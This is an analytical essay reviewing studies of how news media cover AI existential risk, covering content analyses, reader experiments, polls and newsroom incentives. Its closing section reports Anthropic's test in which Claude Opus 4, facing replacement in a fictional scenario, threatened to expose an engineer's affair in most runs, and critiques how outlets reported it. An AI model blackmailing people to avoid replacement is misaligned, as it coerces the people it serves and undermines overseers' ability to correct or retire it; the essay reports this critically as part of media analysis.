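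João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they concluded that the three newspapers had not simply amplified hype. The coverage presented AI as inevitable but its course as still open. Magalhães and Smit propose the term "mediated technological drama" for such coverage, in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over a technology and journalists take part. Comparisons with nuclear weapons or climate change recurred in all three newspapers.

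The theatrical idea fits some of what happened later. For example, Derbyshire's astonished reply to Hinton on Newsnight made her part of the story she was reporting. But the University of Manchester gives no percentages, so its account is more useful for describing catastrophe stories than for judging how common they were. Magalhães also argues that journalists served the interests of large technology companies by treating AI as inevitable, and should have given more space to people who want to resist it. This criticism is about framing, so it could be fair even if every article was accurate.

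Pictures have also become less sensational, or were never as sensational as the best-known examples. Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, in *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, examined 818 images that six German print outlets published with AI articles in 2019 and in 2022–23, and found that people appeared more prominently than robots. However, these images accompanied stories about AI in general, while the Terminator pictures of 2012 accompanied stories about extinction, so editors may still use robot pictures for stories about catastrophe.

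### How much of it is about existential risk?

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, give the clearest figure. They gathered 42,853 English-language articles published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the articles that mentioned harm from AI, summarise each harm and sort the summaries into categories. GPT-4o found harms in 16,312 articles, and existential risk appeared in 7.24% of those.

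About half of the 16,312 articles covered what the researchers call societal risks, mainly lost jobs, economic instability and political deception. A third covered legal risks and rights, such as privacy and discrimination. Of the six categories reported, existential risk received the second-least attention, ahead of only environmental harm (1.86%). The existential category is also fairly broad, including loss of control over AI and systems that act against human interests, as well as extinction.

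The 7.24% is a share of articles about harm. If none of the other articles mentioned existential risk, it appeared in just under 3% of all AI coverage. Allaham and colleagues call existential risk "a small but not entirely insignificant part" of the reporting. That is fair, since 3% of this sample is still nearly 1,200 articles, but so small a share does not suggest that the press is obsessed with existential risk.

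The figure is an estimate, because GPT-4o was not very good at sorting the harms. Two of the researchers categorised 1,060 harms by hand, and the model scored only 0.60 out of 1 against their answers on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false ones. The researchers therefore kept only the categories in which the model found at least 70% of the cases the humans found. In some of those categories, around a third or more of its labels still differed from the human ones. The true share for existential risk could be several percentage points higher or lower, but only a far larger error would bring it level with economic harms, which appeared in about a quarter of the articles.

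The share of articles about harm that mentioned existential risk varied somewhat by region. It was 9.0% in Europe and the Middle East, 6.7% in North America, and lowest in Africa. It varied by a similar amount with politics, from 9.1% for right-wing outlets to 6.8% for left-wing ones, as rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The share for right-wing outlets in Oceania was 23.1%, but that figure is based on few articles.

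In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, the same three researchers (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorted harms from 12,385 articles in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa into seven categories. One category, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", appeared in 20.0% of the American articles and 21.4% of the Israeli ones. The category includes extinction, but also chatbots with rules that users can easily break. The study has no separate figure for existential risk, so these much higher percentages don't show how often the press covered it. The study also draws on the same news database and months as the 27-country study, so it can't serve as independent confirmation.

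It does report that when American outlets on the left wrote about AI safety, they tended to mean that the systems were unreliable, while outlets on the right tended to mean mass harm or the end of humanity. Under the same headings, outlets on the right worried that governments and companies would misuse AI to promote left-wing views, and outlets on the left worried that AI would spread far-right ones. Priorities also differed by country. Harms to the economy, society and the environment appeared in 44.6% of South African articles and 25.1% of Israeli ones, while British outlets wrote most often about criminals and other malicious users.

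The political results seem to conflict with those for the three American dailies, where the right-leaning Wall Street Journal was the most positive about AI. But the Journal is a business newspaper that charges its readers, and Allaham and colleagues relied mostly on free sites. Their figures also cover only articles that mention harm, so an outlet could be enthusiastic about AI in most of its stories and still bring up extinction when it wrote about danger.

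### Why the findings seem to conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears when the samples and the counting rules are set side by side.

| Study | News sampled | Period | What the researchers looked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three American dailies | July 2021 – June 2022 | Whether benefits or costs dominate an article |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 18 popular free sites | May 2022 – May 2023 | Any danger frame in a sentence about AI |
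| University of Manchester | One daily each in the US, the Netherlands and Brazil | June 2020 – September 2023 | Recurring ways of presenting AI |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | Mostly free national outlets | January 2022 – October 2024 | Types of harm, including existential risk |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | Mostly free national outlets | January 2022 – October 2024 | Types of harm, with extinction inside a wider category |

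The answer depends most on the counting rule. Among the 208 articles in the three American dailies, benefits dominated more often than costs did. Yet at least 64% of the articles mentioned some cost, because many mainly positive writers included a drawback. If the coders had recorded only whether an article mentioned a problem, which is in effect how the danger frames are counted, they could have reported widespread concern from the same articles.

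The year matters too. Nearly all the studies that found optimism looked at coverage from before ChatGPT, and the only before-and-after comparison found that coverage of danger increased. Some of that increase may reflect new outlets taking up the subject, rather than a change in tone at the outlets already covering it. About 1% of the Fox News articles in the sample came from the first six months, and the Indian sites had also published little about AI until then.

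Earlier studies relied on a narrow selection of newspapers. According to Ryazanov and colleagues, the New York Times was the main source for several of the largest. In one earlier sample of 3,098 articles, a single reporter, Cade Metz, had written more than 200, so findings about "the media" may partly reflect the work of a few reporters. Including more popular outlets would not necessarily have revealed more sensationalism, since the free outlets in 27 countries seldom mentioned existential risk. Serious newspapers also differ greatly from one another. The share of mainly positive articles differed by 29 percentage points between the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, about four times the rise in danger frames after ChatGPT.

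Headlines are harder to assess. Roe and Perkins (2023) studied 671 British news items from January to May 2023 but read only the headlines. According to the Reuters Institute, they found AI presented both as a solution to society's problems and as a source of "imminent and systemic dangers". Most studies of full articles find less dramatic coverage, but Roe and Perkins may accurately describe what people see if they only scroll past the news. Researchers would have to compare each headline with its article to find out whether headline writers add the drama. In the coverage of Coxon, some headlines were more extreme than their articles and others were more careful.

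### Tone is not accuracy

These researchers all coded articles by topic or tone, and none checked the articles' claims against the evidence or against what the sources had said. Coding by tone counts a cheerful article as positive even if it repeats a company's false boast, and counts an accurate report of a cyberattack as negative. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026), a study of English and Spanish news, takes the same approach and sorts coverage into six narratives, such as "AI versus human" and "technology as business". Sorting articles this way can show which narratives journalists use but not whether the articles are accurate, since true and false stories can fit the same narrative.

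The coding rules often removed the details needed to recognise sensationalism. Vicsek and colleagues told their coders to treat a cost the same way whether an article presented it as possible or certain, unless the article called it unlikely. This suited their comparison of benefits with costs, but it meant that "AI could kill us all" and "AI will kill us all" would have received the same code. They also reserved "hype" for extremely positive expectations, so an exaggerated warning would not have counted as hype. In the two studies by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, GPT-4o sorted its own summaries of the harms, which could have left out qualifiers.

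*AI Hype in Journalism* (2026), the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Digital Journalism*, raises a deeper objection to counting words. It treats hype as a system that runs through journalistic norms, the status of technical experts and the promises of the technology industry. If that is right, a soberly worded article can still contribute to hype, for instance by accepting a company's view of which questions matter. The objection has some force, since the most common sources in AI news work for companies. But if sober wording doesn't rule out hype, it is hard to say what evidence would show that an outlet was free of it.

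Researchers could measure sensationalism more directly by taking a few hundred articles about catastrophe claims, finding the original post, interview or paper behind each one, and checking whether the journalist kept the attribution, conditions and dates. This would not require knowing the true probability of extinction. Coders would probably agree on these details more often than on whether a claim matched the evidence.

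The studies also don't cover September 2026, the period that prompted the latest complaints. The two most recent samples in the table end in October 2024, 23 months before Coxon's posts. *Disappointment or hype?* appeared in January 2026, when its articles from the three American dailies were more than three years old. Software can shorten that delay, but the studies in the table would still have missed some of September's most excited moments, such as Guthrie's "Doomsday warning!" on television, because they sampled newspapers and websites.

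## Does alarming coverage change what readers believe?

Content analysis measures what journalists wrote, but readers may take something quite different from the coverage. Critics of catastrophe stories usually allege two harms to readers. The first is that fear of extinction distracts people from what AI is doing now, such as discriminating against job applicants or spreading false information. The second is that people who hear repeated warnings stop listening, so they ignore a later warning that is right.

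Evidence on whether alarming coverage changes readers' beliefs is easy to misread, because researchers and pollsters use the word "concern" for several different things. Awareness is whether people know of a risk and think it could happen. Worry is how much it troubles them. Support for policy is what they want governments or companies to do about it. A story can raise awareness without changing worry or support for policy.

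### The distraction hypothesis

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public discusses risk, quotes it as an example of critics who want to push existential risk aside. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into two steps. According to this argument, talk of extinction leads to effects such as more hype and investment and a bigger public role for technology executives, and these effects then draw attention away from real harms. The paper questions both steps. ChatGPT, for instance, could have caused both the investment and the fear of extinction. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from current harms.

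Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Three groups each saw five headlines with opening text, about either existential threats, immediate harms or AI's benefits. A control group saw none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and openings in the style of the New York Times, so that what the three groups read would differ only in subject.

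Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. The table gives the average effect of the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

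| What participants rated | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI could cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI could cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI could cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Immediate harm is likely | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
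| Immediate harm would matter | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made existential harm seem slightly more possible. An increase of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to about one participant in four moving up one step. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, the figures for those harms would be negative, but six of the seven are positive. The one decrease, in the second experiment, narrowly missed statistical significance. The same measure rose slightly in the third experiment, which was larger and had participants rate every statement instead of one picked at random.

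Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi's conclusion that the public debate "shouldn’t be ‘either-or.’"

This is the best evidence on the subject, and it counts against the simple version of the hypothesis, in which readers have a fixed amount of concern and worrying about extinction leaves less for other harms. The title claims a little more than the data support, since Hoes and Gilardi report only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. The three main measures are also closer to awareness than to worry, since someone can believe AI could cause job losses without worrying about them. Participants also thought existential harm would matter about as much as immediate harm or AI's benefits, which is a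 strange answer if they were picturing extinction. Hoes and Gilardi asked about a petition and AI policy in some of the experiments, but the article's main text gives results only for the ratings, so it provides no evidence about support for policy.

The experiments also tested how readers respond to catastrophe more than how they respond to sensational writing. The headlines imitated the style of the New York Times, which is much more restrained than "Doomsday warning!", and participants saw no pictures of the Terminator. Participants answered in one sitting, so the results can't show whether the effect lasted a week or what months of such headlines would do.

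Distraction could also happen before any reader sees a headline. If an outlet's only AI reporter spends September on extinction, her story about a biased hiring program doesn't get written. An experiment that supplies the headlines can't detect that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, makes a similar distinction. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result weakens the hypothesis for individuals, but leaves open whether talk of existential risk affects funding, the choice of experts and the attention of regulators. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can hide documented harms from view. Surveys of the public can't settle that claim, because it is about institutions.

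### What a single story does

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise public awareness of existential risks, tested real news items on 350 American adults recruited through an online panel. It gave each group of 50 one article or video from The Economist, CNBC, CNN, Fox News or TIME. Before and after seeing it, participants named three events that could cause human extinction in the next century, estimated the chance of extinction, and rated their concern about AI from 0 to 10.

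All seven items raised all three measures. Awareness, judged by answers about possible causes of extinction, rose for 52% of those who saw The Economist's item and for about 30% of those who saw either of Fox's. The average estimate of the risk rose by 11 percentage points after a TIME article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long argued that superintelligence would kill everyone. It rose by about 4 points after each of two others, another TIME article and Fox's written one. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

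The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets have more influence, since more than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and TIME, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox groups. That may be right, but the items also differed in content, length and speakers. The groups were so small that the gap between The Economist (52%) and CNN (48%) amounts to two people.

The design has a more basic problem. The Observatory describes no control group, and participants who answer questions about extinction, read an article about AI and extinction, and then answer the same questions again can easily guess what the researchers hope to see. The researchers had a reason to want that result, because their organisation exists to spread this message. The Observatory also overstated one increase. Between December 2022 and April 2023, the share of participants who named AI as a possible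 cause of extinction before seeing any news item rose from 6.9% to 12.3%, which is an increase of 78%, not the 178% it reported.

Still, the result is in the same direction as the one Hoes and Gilardi found using control groups and far more participants. A news item about extinction makes readers more aware of the idea, at least for a few minutes, and probably more worried.

*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, an earlier Observatory study of American and Dutch readers, found that awareness rose but the share who endorsed military involvement in AI development did not. Military involvement is an odd policy to test, since a frightened reader might well oppose it, but the result still shows that greater awareness does not necessarily bring political support.

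### Belief without mobilisation

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) accept that AI could cause human extinction and want the public to demand regulation, but they argue that warnings of extinction won't produce that demand, for three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death and react defensively to them. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unreal. Finally, they engage poorly with dangers that have no connection to their own lives.

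A survey of 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, tested 18 messages about AI, three each on children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

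This method only ranks messages against one another. Nobody measured opinions before and after, so the lowest-ranked message might still persuade many people, and the highest-ranked might persuade few. Each theme also had only three messages, and a single unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health score. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they are inferring the psychology from research on other subjects. Their strongest claim, that most people dismiss a reminder of death, fits badly with experiments in which readers of extinction stories became more concerned. All four researchers work for campaign, communications or policy organisations, but there is less reason than usual to suspect bias because they were arguing against a message that many of their allies use.

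They also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed low even after the 2023 statement on extinction, while reports of teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots prompted many more searches, including for "AI regulation". They discuss one counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, about nuclear war, which did affect public opinion. They point out that its viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many had lived through the Second World War. By that reasoning, an event such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face could make later warnings easier to take seriously.

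A poll from before that attack supports their main point better than the message test does. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters conducted between May 29 and June 3. 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The title's "don't care" is unfair to people who were asked to pick two issues and may have had more immediate worries, such as rent. But if a quarter of voters can think extinction is likely and still rank AI below other concerns, convincing more people of the risk won't necessarily create pressure on politicians.

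These findings are not a guide to what journalists should report. Campaigners may choose the message that mobilises the most people, but a reporter who left out extinction because audiences respond poorly to it would be distorting the news in a different way from sensationalism.

### Has anyone cried wolf?

The crying wolf objection rests partly on past technology panics, as in the sceptical columns of 2026, and partly on the claim that AI researchers have already raised false alarms. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, said at the newspaper's DealBook Summit that people were starting to discount predictions of catastrophe because companies keep releasing systems that don't end the world.

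In the fable, though, the boy says there is a wolf when there isn't one. The equivalent would be a failed prediction that a particular system would cause a catastrophe, or that one would happen by a particular date. Such predictions are hard to find among prominent researchers. The 2023 letter and statement gave no date for a disaster. Hinton said that year that AI might surpass human intelligence in five to twenty years, so his forecast can't fail before 2043. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 because it was worried about misuse such as automated misinformation, although people now retell the episode as a story about doomsday.

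The objection has some merit. Some safety groups proposed strict controls for models no more powerful than ones that companies had already released without disaster. A call for caution is not a forecast, but the public may not notice the difference. A warning without a date also cannot be proved wrong, because its authors can keep postponing it. And a warning can look false because people acted on it. Programmers spent years fixing the date error known as the millennium bug, very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and many people concluded that there had been nothing to fix.

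Sensational reporting makes the problem worse by adding dates and certainty. If everybody is alive in 2031, the headlines that turned Coxon's "could" into a deadline will look foolish, even though the "could" will not have been proved false. Readers may then blame researchers for a prediction that a headline writer made, so researchers have good reason to care about dropped qualifiers even when the coverage suits them.

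To test whether repeated warnings make people stop paying attention, somebody would have to follow the same people through months of warnings. The nearest substitute is a question that the polling company YouGov has asked different samples of Americans since 2023: how concerned are they that AI will cause the end of the human race? YouGov first found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure fell to 43% in November 2023, according to YouGov (2023), and to 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. The decline is consistent with the crying wolf objection, but people may also have been getting used to chatbots, or the news may have moved on to other subjects.

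YouGov found that worry rose again after March 2025. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were worried in 2026, up from 42% in 2023. Among conservatives the share was 44%, almost unchanged from 45%. So hearing the warnings of 2023 had not made people permanently unresponsive to them. Exposure to the subject does not explain the political gap well, because right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-wing ones in articles about AI harm up to 2024.

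### Opinion before and after September 2026

The warnings of September 2026 should have changed opinion if coverage ever does, since many people heard them. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% of 1,277 adults said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

Following the news gives people only a weak awareness of AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a survey from that summer in which 59% of Americans said they understood the basics of how AI works. Respondents also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and averaged 48% correct, about what they would have scored by guessing.

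Worry is harder to judge because many pollsters in September asked their questions only once, but two had earlier results for comparison. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, the highest since the question began in March. However, chance alone could produce a three-point difference between samples of this size. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which it described as little changed since March.

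Neither question mentioned extinction, and people could become more afraid of superintelligence without changing their minds about AI in daily life. Other results point to a larger shift. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll taken between September 18 and 21, and its British counterpart, *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, appeared in the week of the warnings. But opinion was already worsening before then. Quinnipiac University Poll found in March that more Americans saw harm in AI than before, and Gallup (2026) found that among adults under 30, trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had fallen from 30% to 20% in a year. Part of any rise in concern in September probably continued that trend.

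Different polls can't supply the missing comparison. In June, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults from September 13 to 15, in which 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. Quinnipiac found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The main difference between these results is the question asked, so they don't show that concern rose from 27% to 63% to 73% in four months.

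Coverage of the Politico poll shows that reporters can exaggerate public fear as well as AI risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reaches a majority only by counting the 26% who saw a moderate risk, and the poll asked about risk, not terror. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) has a fair headline, but its subheading says about two-thirds warned of "moderate risk", when that figure also included people who saw a greater risk.

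The September polls show broad support for cautious AI policy. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% called a slowdown a good thing and 13% a bad one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. In an early October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). But Trippenbach and colleagues noted in 2025 that Americans had also favoured strong regulation in earlier surveys, so the recent polls are poor evidence that the coverage created these majorities.

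LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports an Opinium poll in which almost one in four British people said the warnings had led them to stop using AI or use it less. People often misjudge the causes of their own behaviour, and AI companies could check the claim against their usage figures. Even if it is true, what Hubinger and Amodei said might have caused the change, whether or not sensational headlines contributed.

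Groups with similar beliefs about the danger also don't always agree on policy. In the Politico poll, 17% of respondents on both the left and the right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. But 58% on the left wanted to pause its development, compared with 44% on the right.

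## What shapes the way a journalist frames a catastrophe claim?

In a 2024 essay republished by Nieman Lab, Timothy B. Lee, who has covered technology for the Washington Post, Vox and Ars Technica, argues that journalists' two standard ways of making technology interesting to general readers both encourage exaggeration. One is to find a technology that might be the next big thing. Reporters who have pitched such a story have a reason not to ask too many sceptical questions, because the answers could kill the story and waste the work. The other is to catch a large company behaving badly, and reporters trying to do that gain little by giving the company the benefit of the doubt.

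Lee's examples range from Uber's recruiting to slow iPhones, but a warning from inside an AI company fits both templates. A journalist can present the technology as powerful enough to end the world and its makers as gambling with everyone's lives.

### What readers click on

Online editors can see how many people click on each headline, and negative wording gets slightly more clicks. The best evidence comes from Upworthy, an American site known for clickbait, which randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story and recorded the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, with more than 53,000 headlines. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

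Those are relative changes. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word added about three clicks for every 10,000 times the site showed the headline. That could add up for an outlet with millions of readers, but it is not a strong incentive. The category was also broad, and its most common words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", so an editor can't use the average to predict the effect of "extinction".

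*Linguistic effects on news headline success* compared 24,333 pairs of headlines from the same Upworthy archive, so it does not independently confirm the earlier finding. Negative words were again more common in the winning headlines, but positive words made no clear difference. Words such as "I" and "she" helped more than negative words did. Together, all the wording features predicted the winner only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

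The finding about "I" and "she" may matter more for AI coverage than the one about negativity. The argument that superintelligence could kill everyone had been in print for years before Coxon's resignation linked it to a  specific person, a 27-year-old.

Serious newspapers seem to face incentives similar to Upworthy's, though Upworthy was not a typical news outlet. *How-to Present News on Social Media* (2020) estimated what happened when outlets promoted a plainly worded headline with a clickbait tweet. The New York Times, The Economist and HuffPost probably got more retweets, likes and replies, while Fox News got more retweets and likes but fewer replies. The tweets were not randomly assigned, so these estimates are weaker than Upworthy's. People also share negative articles more, and *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* points out that this gives journalists a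 reason to write more of them.

The Upworthy experiments compare headlines for the same story, so they can't show how many readers an editor gains by choosing a frightening subject. That gain may be much larger than the gain from a headline. Nirit Weiss-Blatt collected some examples for Freethink. Steve Rose of the Guardian said that his article on AI's worst-case scenarios had attracted five times as many readers as the one on best-case scenarios. Microsoft's chief technology officer called Kevin Roose's account of a disturbing conversation with the Bing chatbot one of the most-read stories in the history of the New York Times. But people are more likely to report a frightening article's success than its failure, so such examples may overstate the gain. The Guardian's two articles also differed in more than tone, so fear may not explain the whole difference in readership.

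Calm news, by contrast, tends to attract few readers. When Waymo reported in December 2023 that its driverless cars had 75% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers on the same roads, another reporter told Lee that he would "write something short that no one will want to read".

Journalists also have a respectable reason to prefer bad news. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, told Weiss-Blatt that one of the main functions of news is to hold people to account, and that congratulating a company on its AI doesn't do that. A newsroom might therefore choose a warning over a success story even if it ignored its traffic figures.

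### News on the day of the announcement

AI companies constantly release models and studies, and each release gives newsrooms something to report. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, said in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* that even a day's delay can hurt a story, and that reporters have often moved on to the next product by the time anyone could find out whether the last one worked. Braun and Eckert's *Hype vs. Doom* reports that German journalists at a workshop run by the Leibniz Institute for Media Research said newsrooms mainly cover AI when something new, unexpected or problematic happens, which leaves little room for longer analysis.

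An old argument about catastrophe therefore needs a new event to get covered. Coxon's resignation was such an event, so the impact of his posts, which Prospect found odd, fits the ordinary rules of news. Those rules also make a forecast easy to report but hard to revisit, because the predicted date comes years after the reporter has moved on.

Companies also influence what reporters say about each release. Felix Simon, who researches AI and news at Oxford, told Straight Arrow that reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. On a panel summarised in the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026*, Joanna Kao of the Pulitzer Center said that many stories are "big tech narratives" that make AI seem scary and complicated, which intimidates people out of asking how it works. Akshat Rathi, a climate reporter at Bloomberg, called it a red flag that much AI coverage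 cites no experts. Niamh McIntyre of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism complained that journalists sometimes write about AI in an "almost magical way". According to InPublishing, she wants them to ask "all the mundane questions we’d ask of any other powerful system".

These are the impressions of a few specialists, none of whom gave a count. They fit the link between insider sources and positive articles in the three American dailies, although insiders may be the ones who are frightened when the claim is about catastrophe.

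### Sources who can't talk and reporters who can't check

The people who know most about frontier AI often can't discuss it publicly. Lee writes that the most knowledgeable technologists tend to work for big companies that don't let employees talk to reporters. Employers can also have staff sign confidentiality agreements that may still apply after they leave.

Secrecy affects what sources can tell reporters. A former employee can usually say that he is frightened, but may not be free to describe the unreleased model or internal test that frightened him. Coxon disclosed no company secrets, whether or not an agreement stopped him, so reporters had his beliefs and job history but no documents to examine.

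McIntyre gets around the problem by approaching the industry's lowest-paid workers, such as data labelers and content moderators, who are often more willing to talk than their better-paid colleagues. They can expose how a company treats its workers, but they are unlikely to know whether an unreleased model could escape human control. University researchers could help answer that, but Lee has found few computer scientists who are willing and able to speak to the press. He suspects that being quoted in the press carries less prestige in computer science than in law or economics.

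Reporters also struggle to check what they hear. Lee has a master's degree in computer science and says few technology reporters have similar training, partly because software engineers earn more. Publishers have little reason to compete for such people, since most readers can't tell when a technical detail is wrong. At Ars Technica, which many engineers read, commenters would point out even a slight error within minutes. A general news outlet doesn't face that pressure, and a rigorous reporter might cost it money by rejecting sensational stories.

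Lee gives the example of a Reuters report from November 2023. OpenAI staff had reportedly written to their board to warn that Q*, a system that could solve grade-school maths problems, might threaten humanity. Reuters told readers that researchers saw maths as a step towards humanlike reasoning, but didn't mention research that OpenAI had published that May on solving maths problems in small steps. Q* may have alarmed its developers for reasons no outsider knew. But a reporter who had read the May research could have told readers what kind of advance Q* probably was, so that they could judge the warning for themselves.

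The German journalists said they mostly had to learn about AI in their free time. They also blamed limited expertise for the habit of using "AI" as a single label for very different technologies. This is especially damaging in stories about extinction, where readers need to know whether the speaker means today's chatbots or a future system that improves itself.

### Reporters following one another

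Social media can make a subject seem more important than it is. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic told Straight Arrow that journalists come to feel the whole world is discussing something because people on their timelines are, and that the Twitter era has produced a "swarming effect". Participants at the German workshop thought the algorithms that distribute news drove AI hype more than journalists' news values alone did. Lee adds that reporters often write clickbait headlines to rank higher on Google and Reddit.

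The evidence for swarming is weaker than the evidence on headlines because it consists of journalists describing their own experience. In September 2026, several outlets attributed Hubinger's 10% estimate to Coxon. They may have copied one another, but busy reporters could also have confused the two men independently, since both worked for the same company and were giving similar warnings.

### How a test became a blackmail attempt

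Anthropic's blackmail test illustrates how these pressures work together. On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a document in which a company describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. The card was 120 pages long, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025).

The programmer Simon Willison quoted the relevant passage, which Anthropic titled "Opportunistic blackmail". Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to invented emails. The emails implied that another AI system would soon replace it and the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

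The model often threatened to reveal the affair, doing so in 84% of runs in one version of the test. PC Gamer reported that the rate was even higher when the emails implied that the replacement had different values. When Anthropic gave the model more options, the model preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

The 84% figure therefore applies to a situation designed to tempt the model, not to ordinary use. Lee found a similar omission in a Washington Post story, which reported a surge in fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot but not how many miles people had driven with it on.

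Many headline writers left out that the blackmail happened in a test. The headline of Nolan's (2025) Fortune article, *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, could have described a real engineer with a real affair. Nolan wrote in the first sentence that the model "often resorts to blackmail when threatened with being replaced", and introduced the fictional scenario only in the next paragraph. A summary above the article did mention a "fictional test", but someone who saw only the headline would not have known the scenario was invented.

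Ynetnews' headline, *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators*, is worse. It omits the test and misidentifies the victim, because the model threatened an invented engineer at an invented company, not anyone at Anthropic. Axios made a milder version of the mistake about the victim by describing the emails as being about the model's creators. Its headline was more careful about the result, since a test can show an "ability" to blackmail, but it didn't mention the test either. PC Gamer put the 84% in its headline and attributed it to Anthropic, but used the word "rollouts", jargon for runs of a test. A reader who didn't know the term could have thought the figure described the model's usual behaviour.

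Other outlets reported the test conditions without making the story dull. eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced* included the words "simulated" and "fictional scenario" in its opening paragraph. Notebookcheck opened by describing a test that "corners" the model and specified that the blackmail occurred "in this narrow setup". Fortune and Ynetnews could have fixed their headlines by adding "in test".

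Some reporters who described the test still left out a less obvious detail. Quartz wrote that Anthropic had prompted the model to consider its next steps, and Ynetnews wrote "available courses of action". Neither mentioned that Anthropic had told the model to think about the consequences for *its goals*, an instruction that eWeek quoted. The instruction directed the model's attention to its own interests and may have made blackmail more likely, so readers needed to know about it to judge how spontaneous the behaviour was.

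IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test* had an accurate headline, which mentioned the test and attributed the claim to Anthropic, but a sensational subheading, "When Claude Fought Back". The text beneath the subheading did explain that the model had no ethical alternatives, though this was slightly wrong because the model could have accepted its replacement. The article also concluded that more capable models are more likely to act for their own survival, but one model's behaviour in one scenario can't establish a general rule.

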